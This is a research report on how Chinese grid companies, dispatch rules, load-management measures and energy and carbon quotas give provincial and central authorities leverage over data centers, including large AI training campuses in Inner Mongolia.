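# Electricity supply and energy quotas as a means of control over Chinese data centers

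## Who supplies electricity to China's data centers, and how much do they use?

A data center houses computers that store data, run online services and, increasingly, train and operate artificial intelligence (AI) models. In China, nearly all data centers get their electricity from the networks of three state-owned grid companies. Provincial governments decide which users lose power in a shortage, and they use energy quotas to decide which large power users may be built. The state may therefore be able to control data centers without access to their computers. The strength of that control depends first on who operates the grid and how much electricity data centers use.

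### The grid companies and their territories

State-owned enterprises run China's transmission and distribution lines as regulated monopolies, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission & Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide by the Zhong Lun Law Firm. Power generation, storage and retail sales are open to private investors. Private firms run some local distribution networks, but the main network belongs to three companies.

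State Grid is by far the largest electricity supplier, serving more than 1.1 billion people in 26 provinces, according to its annual social responsibility report, 国家电网's *社会责任报告 2025* (2026). China Southern Power Grid supplies nearly 300 million people in five southern provinces, according to Fortune's *China Southern Power Grid* (2026). Both answer to the central government, whose State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) grades State Grid's performance every year. SASAC also acts as the investor in China Southern Power Grid, according to China Services Info's *China Southern Power Grid (CSG)* (2019).

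The third company, Inner Mongolia Power Group, belongs to the government of the Inner Mongolia region and covers only the region's west. According to an official reform plan, *内蒙古自治区电力体制改革综合试点方案* (2016), the region is long and narrow and its grid has two parts, with State Grid managing the four eastern prefectures and Inner Mongolia Power managing the eight western ones.

| Grid company | Territory | National computing hubs in that territory |
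|---|---|---|
| State Grid | Beijing, Tianjin, Hebei, Shanxi, Shandong, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Anhui, Fujian, Hubei, Hunan, Henan, Jiangxi, Liaoning, Jilin, Heilongjiang, Shaanxi, Gansu, Qinghai, Ningxia, Xinjiang, Sichuan, Chongqing, Tibet, eastern Inner Mongolia | Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, Yangtze River Delta, Chengdu-Chongqing, Gansu, Ningxia |
| China Southern Grid | Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou, Hainan | Greater Bay Area (Guangdong), Guizhou |
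| Inner Mongolia Power | Western Inner Mongolia | Inner Mongolia |

The hubs in the last column are eight regions where the central government wants data centers to concentrate. The 2022 policy, "East Data, West Computing", steers computing work from the crowded coast toward inland provinces with more wind, sun and land. In a 2024 plan, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, the government told developers to put new large data centers in the hub clusters first and set a target for the hub regions to hold at least 60% of new computing capacity by the end of 2025.

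The two places in Inner Mongolia that matter most for AI are Horinger New Area, which Xinhua's *Prairie wind propels green computing power development in north China* (2026) places in the regional capital, Hohhot, and Ulanqab, a city about 350 km from Beijing. Inner Mongolia Power (内蒙古电力) supplies both. The direct evidence for Hohhot is a 2023 recruitment list from the company, which offers jobs in the city's supply branches, dispatch office and load-management center. For Ulanqab, the answer follows from the 2016 plan, since the city is not one of the four eastern prefectures. Inner Mongolia Power, which the regional government owns, therefore has direct leverage over what is now one of the country's largest AI clusters, while State Grid has none.

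A data center cannot change its grid company, because national rules on supply areas (*供电营业区划分及管理办法*) allow only one licensed supplier in each area. A large user can choose who sells its electricity, however. According to Chambers, industrial and commercial users at 10 kilovolts (kV) and above must generally buy on the power market, either directly or through a retailer. The contract changes the price, but the power still arrives over the same grid company's lines.

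Some data centers also have a dedicated power line. In July 2025 the operator Zhongjin Data opened a project in Ulanqab where a 16 km line carries power directly from a wind farm to the data center, as reported in 科技日报's *内蒙古乌兰察布：绿色算力成为核心竞争力* (2026). The project has 300 megawatts (MW) of wind and solar capacity and 45 MW of storage. The site uses about 848 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year from it, an average of roughly 97 MW, and is also connected to the public grid. By the end of September 2026, local authorities had approved only 12 such projects for computing facilities nationwide, according to 中国青年报's *算力用电年均新增一千亿度以上，怎么接住？* (2026).

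### Dispatch and the government bodies above it

Electricity is hard to store in bulk, so grid companies' control centers have to match supply and demand from second to second by directing power plants, lines and large users. This is called dispatch. China has five levels of dispatch center: national, regional (covering several provinces), provincial, prefecture-level city and county. A lower center must follow the orders of the one above it. State Grid has a national dispatch center in its headquarters and six regional branches, for the north, northeast, northwest, east, center and southwest. Beneath them are 27 provincial companies, one more than the number of provinces they cover because Hebei has two. China Southern Grid runs its own top-level center for its five provinces.

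The levels roughly follow voltage. The upper centers handle the long-distance lines and the biggest power plants, provincial centers handle the main lines within a province, and city and county centers handle the lower-voltage lines that reach most customers. The size of a data center's connection therefore largely determines which center controls its line.

Government bodies set the rules for this chain from outside it. The most senior is the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central government's planning ministry, which makes power policy, sets the regulated tariffs and approves the largest power projects. The NDRC also manages the National Energy Administration (NEA), which licenses and supervises the industry and is the national authority for dispatch. Provincial energy authorities have the same role within their provinces.

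The legal basis for local power over electricity is Article 6 of the Electricity Law, 全国人大常委会's *中华人民共和国电力法* (1995), which makes the economic department of every local government, down to the county, the electricity authority for its area. The division of work between departments varies by province. In Zhejiang, under 浙江省人大常委会's *浙江省电网设施建设保护和供用电秩序维护条例* (2014), development and reform departments supervise grid construction, while economy and information departments coordinate supply and demand and grid operation.

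Under the State Council's dispatch regulation, as summarized in UNEP's *Regulation on the Administration of Power Grid Scheduling*, nobody may supply or use electricity beyond the plan. The department that issued the plan must approve any change to it.

A provincial government decides who must cut back in a shortage, and the State Grid company in its province carries out the decision. The government does not own that company or run its control room. In western Inner Mongolia the separation is weaker, because the regional government both owns the grid company and oversees its dispatch.

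### How much electricity data centers use

Load is the power a user draws at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Consumption is load added up over time. A 1 GW load running for an hour consumes 1 million kilowatt-hours (kWh), and 1 terawatt-hour (TWh) is 1 billion kWh.

China's data centers used 170 TWh in 2025, or 1.6% of national consumption. The NEA gave this figure at a meeting in Shenzhen in May 2026, as reported by 廖 (2026), in *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*. The share is consistent with the national total of 10,368 TWh in S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). A year has 8,760 hours, so the average load is:

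170 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 0.0194 TWh per hour ≈ 19 GW

The industry association forecasts a national peak load of 1,570 to 1,630 GW in 2026, according to 环球网's *利好!4万亿元,投资方向确定了!*. China's data centers together draw a little over 1% of that.

The NEA expects data centers' share of national electricity consumption to rise to about 6% by 2030, or 800 TWh. That would mean growth of some 36% a year and an average load of about 91 GW. The research firm Wood Mackenzie forecasts a similar 774 TWh, according to China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026). Other estimates, most of them older, are much further apart. Several of those in the table come from Ye (2025), *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*, and the 700 TWh forecast is from Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026).

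| Estimate | Recent consumption | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| NEA, 2026 | 170 TWh in 2025 | 800 TWh |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2026 | | 774 TWh |
| Caixin Global, 2026 | | 700 TWh |
| Goldman Sachs, early 2025 | 200 TWh | almost 600 TWh |
| International Energy Agency, 2025 | 100 TWh in 2024 | |
| Government figures cited by Ye | 77 TWh in 2022, 150–200 TWh in 2025 | 400 TWh |
| China Daily report, 2021 | 200 TWh in 2020 | 400 TWh |

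These figures cannot all measure the same thing, since consumption did not fall from 200 TWh in 2020 to 77 TWh in 2022 while the industry was growing quickly. The gap is most likely because people count different facilities. Ye gives 449 data centers in all of China at the end of 2023, yet 陈 (2026), in *算力用电创新高 多地加码新能源,绿电直连新政开启消纳新模式*, counts 307 in Guangdong province alone in 2026. New construction could hardly explain so many in one province.

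Official statistics also cause confusion because they include a narrower category, "internet data services". China Daily reports that this category used 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026, up 44% from a year earlier. That implies about 34 TWh in the first half of 2025 and perhaps 70 to 80 TWh for the full year, less than half of the NEA's 170 TWh. Presumably the difference is mostly computer rooms that banks, telecom operators and public bodies run for themselves, which the statistics count under those sectors.

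The forecasts also differ because those from before 2026 mostly predate the recent surge in AI computing. The official number for 2030 has doubled from 400 to 800 TWh. We treat 170 TWh as a reasonable estimate of current use and 800 TWh as a planning figure that depends on how many chips China can make or buy.

Growth varies by region. Electricity use in the eight hubs rose by an average of 39.5% a year over the last three years. The rate was 33.3% in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei hub and 66.5% in Inner Mongolia, according to 王 (2026), in *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群*. Internet data services in the city of Ulanqab used 4 TWh in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier, Caixin Global reports. That is an average load of about 0.9 GW and about 8% of the electricity used by internet data services nationally.

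### Training runs and large sites

A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months on thousands of chips, that produces an AI model. The chips process text or other data in small batches. For each batch, they calculate how to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior), exchange their results over a fast network, and apply the adjustment before starting the next. Because the chips have to work in step, the operator usually puts them on one campus and keeps them busy day and night. Both the calculations and the cooling of the equipment use electricity (Tian and Wen, 2026, *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*). A training run draws about as much power at midnight as at noon, all at one point on the grid, while the load of a service that answers users' questions rises and falls with the users' day.

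Epoch AI estimates the size of such sites from satellite images of their cooling equipment, among other evidence. VNET's campus in Ulanqab has about 221 MW of IT power, meaning the power of the computing equipment alone, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). Cooling and other overhead add less than 20% to IT power at data centers in Ulanqab, so the whole site would draw up to about 265 MW at full load. Epoch AI expects the campus to have 700 MW of IT power in the third quarter of 2027. VNET has said that the campus handles work related to training large language models. Huawei's campus in Hohhot has about 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale site in Ulanqab with at least 160,000 Chinese-made chips, 科技日报 reports.

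A data center cannot hide a load of this size from the grid company, which has to build or approve the connection and then meters it continuously. But grid operators can only monitor meters and substations and cannot see how computing workloads run inside a facility, according to Wang Zesen, a researcher at State Grid's northern Hebei subsidiary, in Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026). Grid companies, investors and regulators have not yet settled how to share that information. A steady load of 200 MW suggests training, but a site that runs other computing jobs around the clock could have a similar load.

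Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin Global that training is moving west for cheap energy, while the running of finished models is moving east, closer to users. Clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips have already moved inland to hubs like Ulanqab. The shift matters for control because it puts more of the training load under fewer grid operators.

Northern Hebei, next to Beijing, is an early example of how a concentration of data centers affects a grid. Data centers account for more than 10% of electricity consumption in the area of State Grid's subsidiary there, Wang Zesen said, compared with 1.6% nationally. Local governments can attract projects and start construction fairly quickly, but a connection to a substation at 220 kV or above takes at least three to five years "even in the fastest case". By contrast, Caixin Global reports that builders can deliver a modular AI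 data center in Ulanqab in 100 days.

Ulanqab had signed 109 computing projects with more than 25 GW of IT load by November 2026, according to *风光蓄势 绿算潮起* (王, 张 and 彭, 2026). This is more than the combined average load of all data centers in China in 2025. If connections in western Inner Mongolia take nearly as long as those in northern Hebei, much of that capacity will wait years for a grid connection.

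## By what steps can the grid reduce or cut a data center's supply?

When a Chinese grid company runs short of power, national rules set the order of its responses. It first pays users to reduce their load, then rations power under a plan that the provincial government has approved in advance, then remotely controls the load of users who do not comply. It switches off whole lines only if those steps fail or would take too long. The rules are in the Load Management Measures (*电力负荷管理办法*), which the NDRC administers. They replaced a 2011 version on October 1, 2023 and are in force for five years.

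The duty to obey dispatch orders also rests on rules outside the Measures. The State Council bans using power beyond the plan, Article 21 of the Electricity Law (in the English text on the Asia Pacific Energy Portal) forbids illegal interference in dispatch, and Article 3 of the Power Supply Business Rules (*供电营业规则*) requires both users and suppliers to obey dispatch. A data center therefore cannot lawfully ignore a dispatch order. Officials can lawfully take the compulsory steps in the Measures only when there is a shortage or a threat to the grid, so cutting off a data center for any other reason would need a different legal basis.

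| Step | Who decides | Who carries it out | Notice | If the user refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand response | Local power department, or the grid company on its behalf | Users who accept the invitation | Set by local rules | Penalty under the agreement |
| Orderly power use | Provincial power department, after reporting to the provincial government | Grid company and the users in the plan | At least one day | Order to comply, then load control |
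| Load control | Grid company, against users who fall short | Grid company, remotely | No national minimum | Supply stops in serious cases |
| Line cut for one user | Grid company, after notifying the government | Dispatch center | Set by procedure | The user has no say |
| Outage sequence list | Local government approves the order in advance, dispatch center decides when | Dispatch center | None | The user has no say |

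### Demand response

Demand response is the voluntary, paid reduction of load at the grid company's request. A user signs an agreement with the grid company that sets out each side's duties and the penalties for breach. When a shortage approaches, the grid company sends invitations. Users who accept reduce their load at the agreed hours, and the grid company's load management center measures the result, publishes it and arranges payment. The 2026 trials with data centers are part of this step.

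Under national rules, a user that delivers less demand response than it promised receives only guidance from the load management center and whatever deduction the agreement or market rules provide. Local rules can be tougher. Shenzhen's current plan, 深圳市发展改革委's *深圳市2026年电力负荷管理实施方案*, lets the grid company use remote control on a user that won a demand response bid and then failed to deliver during a shortage. Joining the program is voluntary, but it gives the grid company some control over the user's load.

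Cities differ in how much they expect from this step. Shenzhen wants a dependable reserve of at least 5% of its record peak. Shanghai's orderly power use plan for the winter of 2021 provided for load reductions of up to 1.6 GW with 12 hours' notice (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *上海市经济信息化委关于印发《2021年四季度及迎峰度冬上海市有序用电方案》的通知*, 2021). Of this, 300 MW came from the steelmaker Baosteel, which had agreed to reduce its load on a direct order from the dispatch center.

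### Orderly power use

Orderly power use is China's official name for compulsory, planned rationing of electricity among users during a shortage. A province may impose it only after extra generation, market purchases, demand response and emergency dispatch have failed to close a foreseeable supply gap.

Each year, well before any shortage, the provincial power department and the grid company draw up a plan for cutting load. The provincial government approves it, and the department reports it to the NDRC and the NEA. City and county departments then choose the users and how much load each must give up. This local choice matters more to a data center than anything in the national rules.

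The plan must cover at least 30% of the area's highest recorded load, in six levels of 5% each. A province that cannot reach 30% must include all load outside the protected categories. Planners must first shift load to other hours, then reduce it at peak times, and limit supply only as a last resort. They may not use the plan for blanket rationing to meet energy-saving targets. Departments revise the plan before every summer and winter peak, and they and the grid companies must hold a drill each time.

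When a supply gap appears, the provincial department issues a warning in one of four colors, depending on the gap's share of current peak demand: blue below 5%, yellow from 5%, orange from 10% and red from 20%. The department also reports to the provincial government and starts the rationing plan. The grid company then writes a daily rationing schedule and must notify users at least one day ahead, for example by telephone or text message. As the gap shrinks, the company must let users draw more power again.

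The 30% is a minimum for planning, and a province can ration more than that. If extreme weather or a natural disaster causes a shortage that the plan cannot cover, the province can approve a wider emergency plan, and the requirement to give a day's notice no longer applies.

Users with storage are supposed to discharge it at the peak, and Article 26 requires users to run their emergency generators, which most keep idle, whenever the dispatch center demands it during a shortage. These provisions matter especially for data centers, which usually have a lot of backup power from batteries and diesel generators that keep them running when the grid supply fails. A data center ordered to reduce its load by 20 MW can start 20 MW of diesel generators and leave its computers running. This helps the grid as much as switching off the computers would, since the aim is to balance supply and demand. A data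 center can therefore comply fully with a rationing order without slowing any computation.

A user that reduces its load too little, or exceeds its limit without permission, first receives an order to correct this. If that fails, the grid company can use load control, and the user bears the consequences.

### Load control

Load control means remotely reducing one user's load through equipment installed on the user's premises. The grid company pays for the control system and for the on-site device, which records the user's load and can adjust it. The user pays for work on its own side, such as modifying switches, and both sign an agreement confirming which load the system can reach. The user may not move, alter or damage the wiring. The government wants the system to cover every user connected at 10 kV (in some places 6 kV) or above, which would include all large data centers.

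Load control does not cover a user's safety load, which Article 36 forbids users to connect to the system. The Measures do not define safety load, but the northeastern city of Panjin's rules on important power users, 盘锦市人民政府 (2023), define it as the load needed to protect people and property. Losing this load would cause deaths or injuries, a toxic leak, fire or explosion, widespread disorder, serious damage to production equipment or heavy direct economic loss. At a steel mill it is a small part of the total, but a data center operator could argue that it includes cooling and storage systems, and perhaps more. How much of a data center load control covers therefore depends on what the operator and the grid company agreed when they connected the site.

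Shanghai's 2021 winter plan shows how quickly the system is meant to work. The load management center would notify about 25,000 users and then reduce their load in four rounds, after 30, 35, 40 and 45 minutes. Together the rounds would cut 3.5 GW, half of the plan's 7 GW. That is an average of 140 kW per user, so this fast reserve would come mostly from many small users. These are planned targets, and they are little guide to how the system would perform on a single 200 MW site.

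### Line cuts and outage sequence lists

In a line cut, a dispatch center orders the power line that feeds a user to be switched off. This requires no equipment on the user's premises and no agreement about what to connect. Unless the grid company makes an exception, the safety load also loses power, and the user has to rely on its own generators.

The Measures provide for line cuts in two situations. If a user's refusal is serious and could endanger the grid, the grid company notifies the government and stops the supply by the prescribed procedure. In an emergency, it switches off lines in the order set by an outage sequence list, which a local government has approved in advance. It doesn't have to give notice in that case, and the dispatcher needs no new permission because the government has already approved the order.

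Shanghai has three such lists, which the city's commission approved in July 2021 with the consent of the city government. Each has its own condition (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2021).

The over-capacity list is for a city that uses more power than it can get. The grid company may use it only when local power plants are at their maximum, it can buy no more power from outside or the lines into the city are full, and it has exhausted load control on every user it can reach. Every line on the list must be a dedicated line to an industrial user at 10 kV or above, and cutting it must not cause casualties or major equipment accidents. Government offices, hospitals, finance, communications and important power users must keep their supply.

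The emergency load-shedding list has a looser condition for use, a threat to grid security. Dispatchers should in principle spare important users. If they cannot, they must leave those users enough power for safety and emergencies.

The third list consists of the main transformers in 220 kV substations, each of which supplies many lines. Dispatchers may shut these down only after a major failure in the power system, when they have to reduce load very quickly to keep the grid stable or to prevent or contain a large blackout. The commission made no exception for important users in this list, so a data center that the first list would spare could still lose power under the third, along with everyone else in its district.

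For all three, the grid company may report to the commission during the cut or afterwards.

南通市人民政府's *市政府关于同意南通电网2022年度事故限电序位表的批复* (2022) lists 206 power lines in the order that Nantong, a city in Jiangsu province, would cut them in a grid emergency, with the load and main customers of each. The first 149 are customers' dedicated lines, mostly to factories. They include a 45 MW line to chip-packaging plants and a 32 MW line to a circuit-board maker, so being in a high-technology industry did not keep a company off the list. The remaining 57 also supply homes. Lines to important users and public services would make up a third tier, which in principle the city does not schedule for cuts. Steel mills keep a minimum load for safety, which is 4 MW on the line listed at 55 MW. The list does not name any data centers.

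The Nantong list also includes users with two lines. Jiangsu Hengke New Materials, a local company, has two 220 kV lines with 69 MW on each, listed at 31 and 32. A second line protects a user against a fault on the first, but not against a dispatcher who switches off both.

Large data centers probably resemble Hengke more than an ordinary office building. The highest load on any 110 kV line in Nantong's list is 76 MW, so a 200 MW campus would presumably need several such lines or a 220 kV connection. Under the Power Supply Business Rules, a user that needs 110 kV or more must design its receiving equipment as a terminal substation, the end point of the line. No other customer should then depend on the lines into the site, so a dispatch center could cut it off without affecting its neighbors.

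However, the loss of such a site is a large event for a smaller city. Zhongwei, a data center hub in Ningxia, has its own thresholds in the classification of large-scale blackouts (*大面积停电事件分级标准*). A loss of 20% of the city's load counts as the lowest of four blackout grades. If the load is at least 600 MW, a loss of 40% counts as the next grade up. On a 600 MW grid, 40% is 240 MW, about the size of one large AI campus. The thresholds come from rules on accidents and may not apply to a deliberate cut.

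### A shortage in Shenzhen

For example, Shenzhen's 2026 plan provides for load cuts of up to 7.2 GW, or 30% of the city's record peak of 24.01 GW, in six levels of 1.2 GW each. Apart from demand response, the plan relies on two groups of users. The first is ordinary factories with steady, fairly small loads, which take whole days off in rotation and keep only their safety load. The second is users that must run continuously but can reduce their load for short periods, including the city's 100 largest industrial companies and commercial users. A data center fits the second group much better.

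| Level | Shortage | Factories in rotation | Continuous users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 1.2 GW | Demand response only | Demand response only |
| 2 | 1.2–2.4 GW | Up to 2 days off a week | At least 20% less at peak |
| 3 | 2.4–3.6 GW | Up to 3 days off | At least 30% less |
| 4 | 3.6–4.8 GW | Up to 4 days off | 30% less, possibly one full day off |
| 5 | 4.8–6.0 GW | 5 days off | 40% less, possibly one full day off |
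| 6 | 6.0–7.2 GW | 6 days off | 40% less, possibly one full day off |

Suppose the city expects a shortage of 2 GW next week and a 50 MW data center is in the second group. Two gigawatts is 8.3% of the record peak, so level 2 applies. The district power supply bureau warns the data center seven days ahead. On Thursday the provincial grid company sends the city next week's plan, and by 5:30 p.m. on Friday the Shenzhen grid company has listed the affected users and notified them. By 3 p.m. on the day before a cut, it sets the schedule, which it then confirms by text message. On its assigned days the data center must reduce its load at peak times by at least 20%, or 10 MW. At level 6 it would have to cut 20 MW and might lose one full day a week.

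An ordinary user that ignores text messages and phone calls loses power for 48 hours. For the 100 largest industrial companies and for commercial and other users, the power supply bureau first reports the matter to a district working group, which presses the user to comply. The bureau cuts the power only if the user still refuses after two or more such attempts. A data center would most likely get this gentler treatment. A user that refuses outright can lose its supply contract.

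The schedule changes if the shortage arises or worsens on the day. The warning turns orange, and the load management center calls on users who have signed up to reduce their load at short notice. If that is not enough, the warning turns red. The Shenzhen grid company then has 30 minutes to cut the city's power draw to the quota allotted by the province, first by load control and then, if necessary, by line cuts. If a power plant or transmission line fails and there is no time to organize users, the company goes straight to line cuts. It also uses the outage sequence list if the shortage exceeds 7.2 GW.

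The thirty-minute limit applies to the city's total load, not to any particular data center, and the dispatch center can choose which users to cut to meet it. But if dispatchers can remove load on that scale within half an hour, the time needed to switch off one known site is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### Protected and restricted users

The Measures tell planners whose supply to protect and whose to restrict first.

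| Protected (Article 16) | Restricted (Article 17) |
|---|---|
| Emergency services, main party, government and military bodies, broadcasting, telecommunications, transport, prisons | Projects built, or under construction, in breach of the rules |
| Safety load of chemical plants, mines and similar sites | Companies in industries the state wants to phase out or limit |
| Hospitals, schools, financial institutions, venues of major public events | Companies that use more energy per unit of output than mandatory limits allow |
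| Water, heat and energy supply | Decorative lighting |
| Homes and farming, including fertilizer production | Other companies with high energy use, high emissions and poor efficiency |
| National key projects and military industry | |

Data centers appear in neither column. An operator that wants protection has to qualify under an existing category or persuade its local government to add one.

**Telecommunications.** This is the most direct route to protection, but only some operators can use it. A telecom company's network equipment clearly belongs in the protected group, and Shanghai's over-capacity list also spares communications. It is less clear whether the protection covers a hall of AI chips that the company rents to a customer. The Measures protect users that matter for national security and social order, and that importance is easier to argue for a telephone exchange than for a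 training run.

A data center that the central government designates as a national key project has a strong claim to protection from power cuts. Being in one of the eight computing hubs does not by itself give a data center that status. Local governments can widen the category, however, and Shenzhen has added companies at key points in important industrial and supply chains. A city that wants to shield an AI developer could easily add it to the category.

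**Important power user** is a separate status for users whose loss of power could cause serious harm. Panjin bases its categories on Annex B of GB/T 29328-2018, the recommended national standard on power supply and backup for such users. Its table puts city-level "big data" facilities in the second grade, along with the city's telecom operators and top hospitals. The business environment bureau supervises the big data facilities, which suggests that Panjin had public data platforms in mind more than commercial server halls.

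Shanghai's older rules on important power users (*上海市重要电力用户供用电安全管理办法*) and Chaozhou's 2019 rules (*潮州市重要电力用户管理办法*) limit the status more explicitly. Both include "public data centers" only where national security or the public interest is involved. Under this wording, a government cloud qualifies, but a private AI campus probably does not unless officials decide that its work is nationally important.

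Under Panjin's rules, a second-grade user must have at least two supply circuits, which may come from the same section of the same substation, and enough emergency power of its own for its whole safety load. The grid company proposes a list of these users every December, and the city's power department approves and publishes it. A user on the list should stay out of the ordinary outage sequence, as in Nantong's third tier. A data center with this status is therefore harder to cut off under the rules and better able to run without the grid if it is cut off.

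Officials increasingly treat data centers as high energy consumers, like heavy industry, when regulating energy efficiency. Shanghai's 2026 energy inspections cover computing facilities alongside steel, oil refining and cement, according to 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026). Inspectors check sites with more than 800 standard racks against mandatory energy limits. The sites they will visit include Tencent's AI computing center for the Yangtze River Delta and data centers run by GDS and Baosight, according to 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市2026年度重点行业领域节能监察单位名单* (2026).

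Failing an inspection could lead to power restrictions. Article 17 restricts companies that exceed mandatory limits and, among other heavy users, restricts those below the official efficiency baseline first. Shanghai's 2025 inspection notice applied both standards to data centers. This probably threatens old, inefficient facilities in cities more than new AI campuses. The sites in Ulanqab should do comparatively well because they use relatively little energy for cooling.

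Shanghai's 2021 winter plan treated data centers as ordinary businesses. It grouped large "information service" users with shops, hotels, banks and property companies. After the city had used demand response and load control, these users would reduce their load at peak times on 24 hours' notice. Information service users were to cut a total of 73 MW, about 1% of the 7 GW in the plan. The city would compensate them through their electricity bills, as it would other users who reduced their load under the plan.

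A private data center that trains AI models is most likely an ordinary business under these rules, neither protected nor high on the list for cuts. Its local government can move it in either direction when it revises the plan. The pressure on officials to include it depends on its location. Data centers draw a little over 1% of national peak load, and every plan must cover at least 30% of the local record load, so most provinces could exempt all their data centers and still fill the plan. Northern Hebei, where data centers are heavily concentrated, would have to plan much larger cuts for other users to do the same.

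## What do energy quotas and electricity prices let the state decide about data centers?

Officials can ration electricity only in a shortage, but they can use energy quotas and electricity prices at any time. They use quotas to decide whether a company may build a data center, where, and how large it can be, and they use prices to make some sites and chips cheaper to run than others.

### From a national target to one project

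Under dual control, the Chinese government sets targets for both energy intensity (energy used per unit of GDP) and total energy use. It has set intensity targets since 2006 and added targets for total use in 2016, according to *China's "dual-control" implementation* (Dong and Feng, 2021). The government aimed to cut intensity by 15% in 2016–2020 and achieved 13.2%, S&P Global (2021) reports. It set a target of 13.5% for 2021–2025.

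Officials add up coal, oil, gas and electricity in tonnes of standard coal, which is a unit of energy. One kWh of electricity counts as 0.1229 kg. For a data center that draws 100 MW at full load all year, the sum is:

100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 MWh = 876 GWh

876 million kWh × 0.1229 kg ≈ 108,000 tonnes of standard coal

The NDRC divides the national target among provinces, considering each province's level of development, industries, energy resources and past record. Each province sets yearly targets, files them with the NDRC and divides its share among its cities. When a company proposes a large new project, the office that reviews its energy use checks the project against the local target.

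In a 2021 draft of its dual-control measures, Inner Mongolia proposed limiting that year's increase in energy use to about 5 million tonnes of coal equivalent, shared among its prefectures. Reviewers would reject any energy-intensive project that had not secured a quota. A 100 MW data center would have taken about 2% of the region's allowance for the year, and a 1 GW site more than a fifth. Both shares would more than double if officials counted the coal that power plants burn to produce the electricity, roughly 0.3 kg per kWh. That year the region also closed its cryptocurrency mines, partly to meet its energy targets.

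### The 2021 scheme

In September 2021 the NDRC revised dual control in *完善能源消费强度和总量双控制度方案*, which made the limit on total energy use more flexible and the intensity target stricter. Each province had a basic intensity target, which it had to meet, and a more ambitious incentive target. A province that reached the incentive target no longer had to meet its limit on total energy use.

Several other changes affected which projects a province could afford to approve:

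- Renewable electricity beyond a province's required minimum did not count toward its total if the province also passed a higher, incentive-level threshold.
- The central government kept back part of the national total for major projects. It could also leave the energy use of projects approved by the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council out of a province's assessment.
- A province short of quota could buy some from a province with a surplus, as long as it met its own basic intensity target.
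- Provinces that fell behind the basic target had to delay or limit approvals for energy-hungry projects, and any new one had to replace at least as much existing energy use.

The scheme also directed provinces to give priority to households, modern services, high-tech industry and advanced manufacturing. A data center could benefit as a high-tech business or lose out as a heavy user of electricity. The NDRC kept a closer watch on projects that would add 50,000 tonnes or more and were classed as both high-energy and high-emission. A 100 MW data center uses twice that amount, but officials mainly apply the classification to heavy industry such as steel and chemicals.

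The targets mattered to provincial leaders personally because the central government passed the results to the department that evaluates officials. It also publicly criticized provinces that missed the basic target and could hold individual leaders responsible in serious cases.

### From energy to carbon

In August 2024 the government announced that it would replace energy targets with carbon emissions targets, according to the State Council's *China to strengthen control over carbon emissions* (2024). From 2026 to 2030, emissions per unit of GDP are the main target and total emissions a secondary one. After emissions peak, which China has promised will happen before 2030, a binding cap on total emissions becomes the main target and emissions per unit of GDP the secondary one, according to Carbon Brief's *'Dual control of carbon'*.

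The rules now in force give total emissions more weight than this order suggests. Under the assessment measures that the Party and the State Council issued in April 2026, *碳达峰碳中和综合评价考核办法*, the central government grades every province each year, starting with 2026. There are five control indicators:

- total carbon emissions
- the reduction in carbon intensity
- total coal consumption
- total oil consumption
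- the share of non-fossil energy

A province that misses any one of them fails and has 30 working days to send the central leadership a written plan for correcting the problem. The grade also counts in decisions about the careers of the province's leaders.

The change from energy targets to carbon targets makes the source of a data center's electricity more important than the amount. A 100 MW site used 108,000 tonnes of its province's energy total unless an exemption applied, but a site that runs on wind and solar power adds little to the carbon total.

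This may matter a great deal in Ulanqab, which has signed 25 GW of computing projects. At full load, they would use energy equal to about 27 million tonnes of standard coal a year, more than five times the growth in energy use that Inner Mongolia proposed to allow for the whole region in 2021. Developers may never build many of them, but the region probably could not have approved them all under the old system without large exemptions. The new system makes approval possible if the power is clean, so control over data centers there depends more on who gets access to wind and solar power.

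### The energy-saving review

In the energy-saving review, the government checks a project's planned energy use. The NDRC's current measures, in force since September 1, 2025, add an evaluation of carbon emissions, according to Climate Cooperation China's *Carbon evaluation added to energy reviews for investment projects*. A company may not start building until the project has passed (Lexis China, *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation*, 2025).

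A project's size determines who reviews it. The table uses Inner Mongolia's version of the rules and converts the thresholds into the equivalent power draw for a site with a constant year-round load.

| Annual energy use, tonnes of standard coal | Constant load | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | Below 0.9 MW | None; the company files a declaration |
| 1,000–5,000 | 0.9–4.6 MW | County |
| 5,000–10,000 | 4.6–9.3 MW | Prefecture |
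| 10,000 and above | 9.3 MW and above | Region |
| 500,000 and above, in key industries | About 190 MW and above | NDRC |

Any data center large enough for serious AI training therefore needs at least the region's approval. The last row counts electricity by the coal burned at power plants, because officials use whichever method gives the higher energy total. At 0.1229 kg per kWh, the threshold would instead be about 464 MW. VNET's campus in Ulanqab, at up to 265 MW, would exceed only the lower threshold, while DeepSeek's planned gigawatt-scale site would exceed both. Whether such projects go to Beijing for review depends on whether the NDRC counts data centers as a key industry.

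Projects that involve state secrets need no separate review, whatever their size. The government therefore could not use this review to limit a classified military AI facility, though it would presumably control such a facility in other ways.

The review is fast. In Inner Mongolia, outside experts have seven working days to assess the application, and officials have 12 to decide, which can be extended by ten. These limits don't include the time the company takes to make corrections. Approval lapses if construction does not start within two years.

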